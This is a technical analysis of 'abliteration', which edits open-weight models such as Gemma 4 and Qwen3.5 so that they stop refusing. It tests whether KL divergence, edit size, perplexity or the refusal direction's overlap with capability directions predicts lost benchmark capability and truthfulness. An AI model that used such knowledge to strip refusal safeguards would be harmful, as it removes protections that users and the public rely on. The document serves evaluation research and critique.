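A model stores its weights in several hundred tables of numbers called tensors, most of which are matrices. The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Relative edit size is the norm of the change divided by the norm of the original:

relative edit size = ‖W_edited − W_original‖ / ‖W_original‖

A made-up matrix has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 1. Its norm is √101, or about 10.05. Each of the three edits below has a norm of 1, so its relative size is about 10%.

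| New diagonal | Relative edit size | Rank of the change | Effect on the first output | Effect on the second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 10% | 1 | Falls by 10% | None |
| 10, 0 | 10% | 1 | None | Disappears |
| 9.29, 0.29 | 10% | 2 | Falls by 7% | Falls by 71% |

The first edit is probably harmless, but the second destroys a signal. If later parts of the model need that signal for arithmetic, the model can no longer do arithmetic, but if they never use it, nothing is lost. Relative edit size can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on what each part of the matrix does.

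Rank is the number of independent directions in which the change acts. Removing one direction from a matrix is a rank-1 change, like the first two edits. Tensor count is the number of tensors that differ by any amount.

Edits of similar size can do different amounts of harm, as two edited versions of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model show. According to results hosted by FriendliAI, the relative edit sizes were 2.83% and 2.72%, and both edits changed the weights in almost exactly the same direction in every tensor they had in common. The first edit changed 42 tensors. The second changed the same 42 and another 20, many of them in early layers that the first did not change. The first version lost 1.7 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MMLU, while the second lost 5.7 and 1.5. The extra tensors are the obvious explanation, although the edits also differed somewhat in strength from layer to layer.

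The number of changed tensors can be just as misleading. In the Abliterlitics data, two edited versions of Gemma 4 E4B differed from the original in the same 381 of 719 tensors. One had a first-token KL of 1.10 and lost 20.9 points on GSM8K and 11.7 on MMLU-Pro. The other had a KL of 0.0017 and gained 0.2 points on both benchmarks. The average change per tensor was 7.5 times as large in the damaged version, but even there a few very large changes accounted for nearly all of the edit, and most of the 381 tensors had hardly changed.

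A count of changed tensors may include some that were never edited. In the Qwen3.5 group, 18 to 48 tensors per model differed from the original only because software rounded them when saving the file. In two versions of Gemma 4 12B, rounding also removed most of each intended change, because the changes were less than 0.1% of the weights and the files were saved in the usual 16-bit format. Abliterlitics tested those two versions by applying the changes while the model was running, so the edit sizes measured from the saved files don't describe the models that produced the scores.

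### Which measure tracked lost capability

Abliterlitics publishes the individual figures but not their correlations with capability, so the Spearman correlations below are calculated from its tables. A negative value means that models with larger measurements tended to lose more on MMLU-Pro, or on MMLU for Qwen3.5.

| Group | Versions | First-token KL | Relative edit size | Tensors changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
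| Gemma 4 E4B | 23 | −0.77 | Not published | −0.54 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10 | −0.69 | −0.19 | −0.35 |
| Qwen3.5 | 12 | −0.82 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

The Gemma 4 12B row leaves out the two versions whose changes were rounded away, and the Qwen3.5 row uses the share of tensors changed because the four original models differ in size. Each group is small and some versions are near-duplicates, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between these correlations mean little. But KL was the strongest predictor in all three groups, and relative edit size was nearly useless in the two groups where it is reported.

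Part of the reason is that, for Gemma 4 12B, Abliterlitics averages the relative edit over only the tensors that changed. In the most damaged version, 620 of 666 tensors changed by an average of 0.84%, the smallest average of the ten versions. Another version looks more heavily edited because its average is 2.2%, but only 12 of its tensors changed. If all tensors had the same norm, the size of the whole edit would be roughly proportional to the average multiplied by the square root of the number of changed tensors. This rough measure has a correlation of −0.49 with the MMLU-Pro change, which is stronger than the correlation for either the average or the number of changed tensors alone, but weaker than the one for KL.

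The rank of the weight change was also a poor predictor of capability loss. Abliterlitics estimates how many directions account for most of each change, and in Gemma 4 12B that number correlates at −0.28 with the change in MMLU-Pro score. One version whose changes were spread over about ten directions lost 0.2 points, while another with clean rank-1 changes in 16 tensors lost 6.2.

Edit size does seem to matter when it is extreme. The clearest case is a pair of Qwen3.5 releases from the same publisher. The version with 2 billion parameters had a relative edit size of 2.41%, as FriendliAI's copy shows, and the one with 4 billion had 9.97%:

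| Original model | Relative edit size | Tensors changed | First-token KL, nats | MMLU change | GSM8K change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 2.41% | 48 | 0.044 | −1.1 pp | −0.3 pp |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 9.97% | 120 | 3.65 | −5.9 pp | −5.5 pp |

The larger model's edit was about four times the size of the smaller model's, and its KL was 83 times as high. It also changed a larger share of the tensors, including kinds that the smaller model's edit did not change, so size may not be the only cause. The other eleven Qwen3.5 versions all had relative edit sizes below 5%, and in that range edit size was of almost no use to an evaluator. For example, the 2.41% edit lowered the MMLU score more than a 4.89% edit did on the 9-billion-parameter model.

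The KL correlations are very different from the −0.03 in Young's 2026 study. His search limited first-token KL to 0.1, whereas the values here run from 0.0012 to 3.65, and the heavily damaged models at the top of that range produce much of the correlation. KL may still have some predictive value below 0.1. Among the 14 Gemma 4 E4B versions that had a KL below 0.1 and had not been extensively retrained, KL's correlation with the change in score was −0.51 on MMLU-Pro and −0.54 on IFEval. With 14 models, correlations of this size are borderline statistically significant, but they are mild evidence that the narrow range of KL in Young's sample partly explains his null result.

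The GSM8K results were less orderly. In the published table, 16 of the 23 Gemma 4 E4B versions scored above the original, although the accompanying text gives the number as 15. Abliterlitics suggests that abliteration can improve math performance by shortening the model's reasoning. However, the largest gain was 2.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.3 points. All 16 gains are also measured against a single run of the original, so if that run scored slightly low by chance, every good edit would look like an improvement. The published answer lengths don't support the explanation either, since eight of the 16 versions wrote longer answers than the original and eight wrote shorter ones. These lengths may not include the hidden reasoning, though.

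### Whether a high KL works as an alarm

A high KL divergence might indicate serious damage, even if KL can't rank versions with minor damage. The table combines all 47 versions from the three groups. The capability test is MMLU-Pro for the Gemma models and MMLU for Qwen3.5.

| First-token KL, nats | Versions | Range of score changes | Versions that lost more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1, full fine-tunes | 4 | −12.5 to −2.8 pp | 3 |
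| Below 0.1, all others | 26 | −2.1 to +0.4 pp | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 10 | −6.2 to −0.2 pp | 2 |
| Above 0.5 | 7 | −22.4 to −5.6 pp | 7 |

All seven versions with a KL divergence above 0.5 nats lost at least 5.6 points. That threshold worked well as a warning sign, though two of the seven are practically the same model and the threshold was chosen after looking at the data. No version had a KL divergence between 0.32 and 0.53 nats, so any threshold in that range would work equally well here.

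Above the line, a higher KL did not mean a larger loss. The Qwen3.5 model had the highest KL, 3.65 nats, and lost 5.9 points, while one Gemma 4 12B version at 2.28 lost 22.4 and another at 0.53 lost 10.8. MMLU is easier than MMLU-Pro, so the Qwen figure isn't strictly comparable. Still, KL clearly doesn't measure damage on the same scale for the Qwen and Gemma models.

The alarm failed on the four models in the first row, all versions of Gemma 4 E4B that had been retrained throughout. Two imitate the reasoning of Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two combine fine-tuning with a refusal edit. One of the models with a refusal edit had a KL of 0.052, which Abliterlitics rates "very good", yet it lost 11.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 14.6 on IFEval. A model with only a refusal edit had nearly the same KL, 0.054, but lost 0.5 and 4.4 points. Abliterlitics concludes that damage becomes visible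 only when KL passes about 0.3, which may be roughly right for plain refusal edits but is badly wrong for these four models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL predicted forgetting after fine-tuning, but they computed it over answers to the new task, not at the first token of everyday replies.

An evaluator who downloads an "uncensored" model often can't tell whether its maker also fine-tuned it. Comparing its weights with the original model's can help, even though edit size is a poor predictor of damage. In all four fine-tuned models, the same 294 tensors across all 42 layers differed from the original, a pattern that none of the plain refusal edits shared. This pattern doesn't by itself indicate damage, but an evaluator who finds it has reason not to rely on a low KL.

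At KL values between 0.1 and 0.5, the loss of capability was hard to predict. Two versions of Gemma 4 12B had KL values of 0.18 and 0.19, but one lost 6.2 points on MMLU-Pro and the other lost 0.2. A third, at 0.28, lost only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro but 16.9 on a test of recognising sarcasm. In the Gemma 4 E4B group, two versions with KL just below 0.3 lost 4.1 and 6.1 points on IFEval but only 0.7 each on MMLU-Pro.

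A high KL can also be a false alarm. *Willing but Unable* suggests this for code models with values around 1.5. Software errors can also inflate the measurement. Abliterlitics at first compared some models with outdated stored predictions from the original, and measured a KL of 1.2 for a version that should have scored about 0.002. Judged by the table above, that sound model would have been rejected. A high reading is therefore a reason to repeat the measurement with freshly computed predictions before rejecting the edit.

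An evaluator also cannot apply a cut-off of 0.5 to a KL value published by someone else. The makers of ten of the Gemma 4 E4B versions had published KL values for them. Nine were 2.8 to 33 times as high as the values Abliterlitics measured for the same versions, and the tenth, 0.0006, was 89 times lower. Abliterlitics attributes most of the differences to a different sample of harmless prompts and the tenth to a different calculation.

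### Empty, truncated and looping answers

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 can reason at length before answering, and evaluation software stops them when they reach a token limit. The answer is empty if the model is still reasoning at that point, and truncated if it has begun to answer. Scoring software normally marks both as wrong.

The version of Gemma 4 12B with a KL of 2.279 produced no answer to 504 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, or 38.2%. Abliterlitics describes these cases as reasoning loops, in which the model goes in circles until its tokens run out. The original did the same on 100 problems. For each model, Abliterlitics reports the ordinary score, the share of empty answers and the accuracy on the problems that the model did answer:

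| Version of Gemma 4 12B | GSM8K score | Empty answers | Accuracy when it answered | MMLU-Pro change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% | |
| KL 0.242 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 88.9% | −4.9 pp |
| KL 0.532 | 68.1% | 21.2% | 86.4% | −10.8 pp |
| KL 0.843 | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% | −5.6 pp |
| KL 2.279 | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% | −22.4 pp |

In the three GSM8K columns, the score equals the accuracy on answered problems multiplied by the share answered. For the last model, 0.860 × 0.618 gives 53.1%. If it had answered the same share of problems with the original's accuracy, it would have scored about 54.8%. Unfinished reasoning therefore accounts for about 27 of the 28.8 points it lost.

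Abliterlitics goes too far in calling accuracy on answered problems "the true capability metric" for reasoning models. A model probably gets stuck more often on hard problems, so the ones it finishes are easier on average. The last model scored 86.0% on 815 problems and the original scored 88.7% on 1,219, but the original might have scored well above 88.7% on those 815. Comparing the two models only on problems both answered would remove much of this bias.

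The MMLU-Pro results also show that the last model did not keep its abilities. It lost 22.4 points, and loops can't have caused the loss because the software compared the probabilities of the answer options directly, without letting the model reason. The model lost 22.2 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks scored in the same way. It could still solve most grade-school problems when it finished reasoning, but it had become much worse at choosing an answer without reasoning. In any case, the model's accuracy on other questions doesn't help a user whose question goes unanswered.

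Truncation can hide damage as well as exaggerate it. When Abliterlitics tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GSM8K with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the limit cut off about 14% of the original's responses before they reached an answer, according to the results hosted by FriendliAI. It cut off only 2.2% of the responses from the edited version with a KL of 3.65, whose reasoning was shorter. That version's published score was 68.8%, 5.5 points below the original's 74.3%. On completed answers alone, accuracy works out at about 86% for the original and 70% for the edited version, a gap of 16 points. The true loss may be smaller than 16 points, since the original's missing answers were probably to harder problems, but it is almost certainly more than 5.5. Another version appeared to lose 2.6 points, but 17% of its responses were cut off, and its accuracy on completed answers was the same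 as the original's.

A tighter output limit can make an edited model look much more capable than the original. Abliterlitics first tested the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with its software's default limit of 256 tokens. The original model began its answers with long commentary, and 53% of them hit the limit before giving the result. It scored 34.5%, while a less talkative edited version scored 60.3%, an apparent gain of 26 points from removing refusals. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the scores were 83.9% and 91.5%, according to FriendliAI's copy. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the edited model's shorter answers. The remaining gap may partly come from them too, because the published results don't show how many answers were still cut off.

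The loss of 20.9 points by the Gemma 4 E4B version with a KL of 1.10 has a different cause. That model did produce 24 empty and 39 truncated responses, but it did so on a separate set of 400 harmful requests, where the original produced none. On GSM8K, all 23 versions answered every problem. Formatting explains a little of the damaged model's loss, which is smaller under flexible marking, where the last number in the text counts as the answer:

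| Version of Gemma 4 E4B | Strict score | Flexible score | Loss, strict | Loss, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 88.0% | | |
| KL 1.10 | 66.0% | 71.0% | 20.9 pp | 17.1 pp |
| KL 0.052, fine-tuned | 60.4% | 81.0% | 26.5 pp | 7.0 pp |

The first edited model had become worse at arithmetic, while most of the second one's loss came from failing to follow the format. Yi's 18.8-point loss under strict marking could have had either cause.

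Flexible marking sometimes lowers a model's score. The original 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model dropped from 83.9% to 75.9%, presumably because it often wrote further numbers after its answer. Evaluators can show readers which kind of failure occurred by reporting both scores and the counts of empty and truncated answers, which requires no further testing.

### The median and maximum KL

Abliterlitics averages first-token KL over 100 harmless prompts, and for some models it also publishes the median and the maximum. These often describe a very different edit from the one the mean suggests:

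| Edited version of | Mean KL | Median KL | Maximum KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0.027 | 0.005 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.309 | 0.009 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 3.65 | 3.55 | 7.31 |

In the first row, the divergences over 100 prompts add up to 2.66 nats, and a single prompt accounts for 1.49 of that. The mean is 0.027 with that prompt and 0.012 without it, so whether this edit scores above or below another edit with a mean of 0.02 depends on one prompt.

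The second row, from an older Qwen model in FriendliAI's copies, has a mean in the unpredictable middle band, but half of its prompts diverged by 0.009 nats or less. The total divergence is about 31 nats and no prompt contributed more than 3.55, so it came from at least nine prompts. The edit left most openings nearly unchanged and drastically changed a minority. An evaluator should read the answers to that minority, because the cause might be harmless, such as a dropped customary greeting, or it might be a refusal that the original should not have given.

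In the third row, the mean and median are nearly equal, so almost every prompt diverged by a large amount. A median of 3.55 nats means that if the original model gave its first token a probability near 1, the edited model gave that token a probability of about 3%. The edit may have changed how the model usually starts its responses. That would produce a large KL on every prompt, whatever happened to the rest of the answer, and would help explain why the highest KL in the data didn't come with the largest loss of capability. Measuring the divergence a few tokens later would test this.

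The median and maximum were no better predictors than the mean. Across the 12 Qwen3.5 versions, the correlation with the change in MMLU score was −0.82 for the mean, −0.83 for the median and −0.70 for the maximum. The maximum was a better predictor than the other two when comparing two of the three edits of the 9-billion-parameter model. The edit with the highest mean and median of the three, 0.320 and 0.121, lost 0.3 points on MMLU and 2.7 on GSM8K. The edit with the highest maximum, 3.14, had a mean of only 0.143 but lost 1.5 points on MMLU and 5.7 on GSM8K.

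## Perplexity, and overlap between the refusal direction and capability directions

KL divergence and edit size measure how much an edit changes a model, but they don't explain why some edits harm arithmetic or programming. In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Tony Cristofano argues that an estimated refusal direction also contains components the model uses for style, grammar, mathematics and code, so removing the direction damages those too. If he is right, evaluators could predict the damage by measuring how much the direction overlaps with those components before an edit. His evidence is perplexity and first-token KL, not task scores.

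### Overlap in two dimensions

Researchers estimate a refusal direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If the two sets also differ in subject or phrasing, the estimate will include some of that difference.

A simplified model might have activations that consist of two numbers, the first for refusal and the second for programming. A pure refusal direction would be (1, 0), and the programming direction would be (0, 1). For directions of length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, so if the estimated refusal direction were (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to the programming direction would be 0.6.

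During a programming task, the activations are (0, 10). Their component along the estimated direction is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, and removing it leaves

(0, 10) − 6 · (0.8, 0.6) = (−4.8, 6.4)

The ablation has weakened the programming signal by 36% and moved the refusal coordinate from zero to −4.8, whereas removing the pure refusal direction would have changed neither.

Removing a direction with cosine similarity *c* to a signal weakens that signal by a fraction *c*² and moves the activations by |*c*| times the signal's length. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, Cristofano found that the refusal direction had a similarity of about −0.22 with a "logic" direction and +0.18 with a "coding" direction. Removing it would weaken those signals by about 5% and 3% and move the activations by 22% and 18% of the signals' length. Whether that matters depends on how later layers use the signals,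 which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

### Calculating perplexity

For a text of N tokens, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(token) )

A perplexity of 6 means the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens at each step. The invented example below gives the probability of each token in "The total is 19 apples" before and after two edits.

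| Token | Original model | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| apples | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Perplexity** | **1.59** | **1.83** | **1.60** |

For the original model, the five probabilities multiply to 0.0972. Their average negative logarithm is 0.466, and the exponential of that average gives a perplexity of 1.59. Edit A makes the model less likely to start with "The" but doesn't affect the arithmetic, and perplexity rises by 15%. Edit B cuts the probability of the right number from 90% to 30%, but perplexity barely changes because the edited model predicts the other words better.

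Perplexity covers every position in a text, so unlike first-token KL, it can detect an edit that changes predictions only after the first token. The log of the ratio of the edited model's perplexity to the original's is the average drop in log-probability per token. Teacher-forced divergence uses the same calculation, but perplexity is measured on text from another source. Like that measure, it doesn't account for the probabilities of tokens that don't appear in the text, and it can improve after an edit.

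### What the comparisons show

Cristofano compared a standard refusal edit with one whose direction he had first "cleaned" to reduce its overlap with chosen capability and style directions. He measured both perplexity and first-token KL on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. His KL values aren't directly comparable with Young's because they come from these passages, not everyday requests. The losses per token in the table are calculated from the published perplexities.

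| Model | Original perplexity | Rise, standard edit | Loss per token, standard edit | KL, standard edit | Rise, cleaned edit | KL, cleaned edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 7.27 | +1.568 | 0.195 nats | 0.622 | +0.028 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.41 | +0.431 | 0.065 nats | 2.088 | −0.024 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.67 | +0.658 | 0.110 nats | 1.337 | +0.004 | 0.016 |
| Ministral-3B | 20.73 | +0.050 | 0.002 nats | 0.097 | +0.060 | 0.018 |
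| Ministral-14B | 14.18 | +1.000 | 0.068 nats | 0.723 | +0.040 | 0.026 |

The cleaned edits changed the models' predictions less. On the 2B and 4B Qwen models, neither edit left any measured refusals, so the smaller change isn't just due to a failure to remove refusal. Ministral-3B is the exception on perplexity, which rose slightly more after the cleaned edit even though KL was lower.

A rise in perplexity is hard to interpret without the starting value. Ministral-14B's rise of 1.000 is more than twice Qwen3-VL-4B's 0.431, but the losses per token are almost equal.

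Perplexity and KL also rank the five standard edits differently, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.10 between KL and loss per token. Qwen3-VL-4B has the highest KL but the second-smallest loss per token, most likely because the edit strongly changed how the model begins a reply but had much less effect on its predictions within ordinary prose.

Cristofano measured perplexity on text from GSM8K and MBPP, but only for the original models and the cleaned edits, and reports no task accuracy. From original to cleaned edit, perplexity on GSM8K fell in three of the five models and never rose by more than 0.044. On MBPP it fell in all five, most in Ministral-3B, from 21.45 to 20.38. Without figures for the standard edits, these results can't show that standard editing harmed mathematics or code, or that cleaning prevented such harm. The paper also describes the MBPP sample as 1,000 examples from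 the standard test set, which has only 500 problems.

A model's MBPP perplexity could fall even if the model hasn't become better at programming. Chat models tend to lay out and explain code in their own way, and an edit that weakens this tendency could make MBPP's terse reference programs more likely without making the model's own programs work more often.

Cristofano acknowledges that perplexity and first-token KL can't replace tests of what the model does. A small change in the output distribution is evidence of retained capability only if task scores also show it, and for the damaged edit of Gemma-4-31B they did not.

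The standard edits may still have done harm, since four of them had KL values above 0.6. But removing a refusal direction doesn't always cause a measurable loss. Nguyen and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions, before and after removing an ordinary refusal direction. Five scores changed by 0.7 points or less, and the sixth fell by 2.1. However, the models could write only four tokens per answer, so the test would have missed damage to longer writing.

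### The choice of text and the easy tokens

A perplexity value applies only to the text used to measure it. Wikipedia articles contain little step-by-step arithmetic, so an edit could damage a model's calculations while barely changing its WikiText perplexity. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found that, for compressed models tested on financial tasks, WikiText perplexity correctly ranked the models by their losses in classification but not in numerical question answering. One compression method, GPTQ, had better perplexity than another, AWQ, but did worse on the numerical questions.

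The correlation between perplexity and accuracy also varies between tests that involve no calculation. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), it was 0.77 on HellaSwag but 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper's explanation is that a multiple-choice score depends on which option the model ranks first, whereas perplexity depends on the probabilities. If compression cuts the probability of the right option from 40% to 20% and that of a wrong one from 20% to 10%, the perplexity of the right option doubles but the model still chooses it.

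Even on suitable text, easy tokens dilute perplexity, as they do teacher-forced divergence. Research on long documents offers a possible remedy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on tokens whose prediction depends on distant context. LongPPL correlates well with scores on long-document tasks, whereas several groups found that ordinary perplexity did not when they compared different models. An equivalent for edited models would measure perplexity only on the numbers in a solution or the operators in a program. In the apples example, the perplexity of "19" alone rises from 1.1 to 3.3 after Edit B.

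### How much the cleaning explains

Cristofano's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing overlap, because his method also repeats the edit and sets its strength in its own way. He also doesn't give the settings of the standard edit. The comparison lacks a control that uses the same method without the cleaning step.

His measurements suggest that this control matters. In one layer of the 2B model, all the concept directions together accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation in the refusal direction. If cleaning removes no more than that share of the refusal direction's squared length, it changes the direction by at most about 11 degrees. Yet first-token KL fell by a factor of 34. The small part that cleaning removed may have caused most of the disturbance, but differences in strength or in the layers edited could also explain the result. The 3.5% figure also seems inconsistent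 with the similarity of −0.22 to the logic direction, which would account for 4.8% on its own, though the two figures may come from different layers.

The paper's theoretical argument has a similar gap. It shows that a small edit at right angles to the changes that would affect capability most leaves capability nearly unchanged. To apply this, Cristofano assumes, without testing it, that those changes lie mainly among his chosen capability directions. He also treats a direction in the activations as if it were a direction in the weights, and the argument covers only small edits.

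### Whether a direction can stand for a capability

The list includes directions labelled "logic", "math" and "coding", each estimated from two sets of typically 10 to 15 prompts. Any two sets of prompts on different subjects yield a direction. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study of political censorship in language models, Frank (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen3-8B. The classifiers perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology, and even prompts labelled at random, because the model had thousands of dimensions and the study used only 48 prompts. A "coding" direction may therefore reflect only whether a prompt mentions code, not the model's ability to write it.

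*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes the claim that removing a direction changes behaviour from the claim that the direction summarises most of what the model represents about a subject. Both held for refusals of harmful requests, but neither held for mistaken refusals of harmless ones. Cristofano tests neither claim for logic or coding. A direct check would be to remove the "coding" direction and see whether the model writes worse programs.

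Small samples also make the measured overlap unreliable. When Frank estimated the same safety direction from 8 and from 120 prompt pairs, the two estimates had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to 0.44. Similarities between directions became stable only with at least 60 to 90 pairs. In one GLM model, the similarity between the political and safety directions was 0.93 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with another.

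*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found much better stability. Small random subsets of its prompts gave refusal directions with an average similarity of 0.96 to a reference direction. The results don't necessarily conflict, because resampling one collection of prompts tests the effect of sample size but not the effect of choosing a different collection. For a vague category such as "logic", the choice of prompts is probably the larger problem.

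A similarity of zero doesn't guarantee independence either, because later layers can combine signals that were separate when measured. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one refusal direction changed how strongly later activations expressed another direction at right angles to it. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found that removing the safety direction also ended political censorship, although the safety and censorship directions had a similarity of only about 0.05.

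Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety has its own directions. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier safety or alignment training. Harmfulness and GSM8K scores fell together. For a similar reduction in harmfulness, removing these directions lowered mathematical ability more than removing random ones did. They conclude that any change along the main directions has a large effect, whatever its purpose. Their experiments concern many directions in fine-tuning updates, not the single direction of a typical refusal edit, so the results don't rule out cleaning the refusal direction. But they do suggest why a strong refusal direction might be hard to separate from useful abilities.

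### Whether overlap predicts later damage

So far, researchers have mostly used overlap to explain damage after finding it. Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred "partial entanglement" from falling test scores, and Young made his suggestion about mathematics after getting his GSM8K results. To show that overlap predicts damage, a study would have to measure overlap before editing, make many edits, and check whether edits with more overlap caused larger drops in task scores. None of the studies discussed here does all of this for refusal edits.

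The closest case involves only low overlap. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that 0.10 of a refusal direction's length lay within a set of directions for moral concepts. After the edit, the model's score on 48 moral choices differed from the original's by 0.02, or about one choice. The overlap theory predicts a small change here, but without a comparable edit with high overlap, the change could be small for other reasons. Frank used a cleaning step like Cristofano's on political directions and reduced their overlap with capabilities from about 7% to zero. In the model he used to compare the cleaned and original directions, refusal rates were identical, but he reported no task scores.

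The largest test of prediction comes from activation steering, which adds a direction while a model runs instead of removing one from its weights. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as giving examples or asking for clarification, and scored the effects on 67 behaviours. Cosine similarity between directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on held-out behaviours, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, did not correlate positively with the effect on refusal.

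One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetrical, but side effects aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough, so a single similarity value can't predict both effects. The size of a side effect depended mainly on the affected behaviour, not the steered one. If the same is true of refusal edits, knowing that written arithmetic is fragile may be more useful than knowing its overlap with refusal. But an AI judge scored these behaviours, and the study didn't test whether answers were correct.

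Other measurements taken before an intervention can predict its side effects better than chance. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examines 300 features in each of four models. Features are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many smaller patterns. Properties such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood was helped predict how consistently the feature would steer and how much it would disturb other features. The most useful property differed between models, so a rule learned on one may fail on another. Duan measured disturbance inside the model, not lost test scores.

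Evidence from weight edits with real task scores is less encouraging, though it comes from robot-control models. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) removed individual skills from these models by subtracting the weight changes associated with them. Some removals cut success on another skill by 50 percentage points or more, but the average similarity between the skills' weight changes did not correspond to which groups of skills survived. That average was only 0.011 in the set with the most data.

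Researchers could use Young's 42 main edits to test directly whether overlap between refusal and capability directions predicts capability loss. They could estimate these directions in his ten original models, using at least 100 prompts per set, and compare the overlap with the losses he measured on coding and mathematics.

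## Truthfulness and confidence after editing

A cautious answer is sometimes also the truthful one. If a user asks why the government is hiding alien spacecraft, a model that declines to go along with the premise avoids both a dubious topic and a false claim. An edit that removes this caution may therefore make false claims more common. TruthfulQA is the test most likely to detect such an increase, because its questions tend to elicit popular falsehoods.

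Arditi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA and five other tests on their thirteen models. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Test | Average change | Range | Models that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 pp | −2.0 to +0.2 pp | 9 of 13 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 pp | −6.3 to +1.5 pp | 10 of 13 |
| ARC (school science) | −0.3 pp | −1.1 to +0.7 pp | 9 of 13 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | −0.3 pp | −1.3 to +0.7 pp | 8 of 13 |
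| TinyHellaSwag (a 400-question sample of HellaSwag) | 0.0 pp | −2.5 to +3.2 pp | 7 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 pp | −5.9 to −1.0 pp | 13 of 13 |

If the edits had no effect, all thirteen models would lose accuracy on a given test only about once in 8,000 tries. Smaller models lost more. The three with 6 billion parameters or fewer lost 4.6 to 5.9 points, and the three with 70 billion or more lost 1.0 to 2.3. The Spearman correlation between model size and the change in score is 0.83.

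Arditi and colleagues attribute the drop in TruthfulQA score to the test's questions being close to topics that models refuse to discuss. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards also lowered its score.

Their example is the question "Why does the government lie about the truth that UFOs are alien ships?" The original 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model replied that the government does not lie about this and that no conclusive evidence supports the claim. The edited model conceded that there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as national security and fear of panic. Its answer is worse because it accepted a false premise that the original had corrected, but it hasn't obviously forgotten anything.

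### A popular edit and a more careful one

A researcher examined the TruthfulQA loss in three forum posts in 2026, none of them peer-reviewed. For the first post, the researcher tested an edited version of Qwen3.5-27B that had about 216,000 downloads. Its MMLU score was 0.7 points below the original's, which could be noise. Its TruthfulQA score fell much more, by 5.75 points on one scoring method and 6.87 on another.

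MC1 counts the questions on which the model gives the best answer a higher probability than any other option. MC2 is the total share of probability the model gives to the true options.

The publisher of the edited version describes its own method as crude, so poor workmanship might explain the loss. The researcher predicted that it explained about 75%. In the second post, the researcher tested this by making a new edit of the same model, using Arditi's procedure for screening candidate directions, and evaluating the original and both edited versions with the same software.

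| Score | Original | Popular edit | Careful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 40.27% | 34.52% (−5.75 pp) | 35.25% (−5.02 pp) |
| MC2 | 58.36% | 51.34% (−7.02 pp) | 52.20% (−6.16 pp) |

The careful edit recovered only 0.86 points on MC2. The researcher attributed that part to implementation and the rest to abliteration itself:

- implementation: 0.86 / 7.02 = 12%
- the edit itself: 6.16 / 7.02 = 88%

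The results were almost the opposite of the prediction. The careful edit did better even though it removed more refusal. On 39 prompts meant to trigger refusals, the original model refused 35, the popular edit 7 and the careful edit none.

The arithmetic is right, but "88% intrinsic" is an overstatement because it assumes that nobody could do better than one careful edit. In another comparison of edited versions of the same model, the popular edit again lost 7.0 points on MC2, but a different release lost only 3.2. If that release removed refusals as thoroughly, the same calculation would put the intrinsic share at 46% or less. The third post also cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who used a refined direction to reduce the TruthfulQA loss by about 40% on their models.

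The two edits also differ by only 6 of the 817 questions on MC1, too few to distinguish 88% from 100%. The experiment does show that passing Arditi's screening, with a first-token KL of 0.034, did not prevent a large loss in this model.

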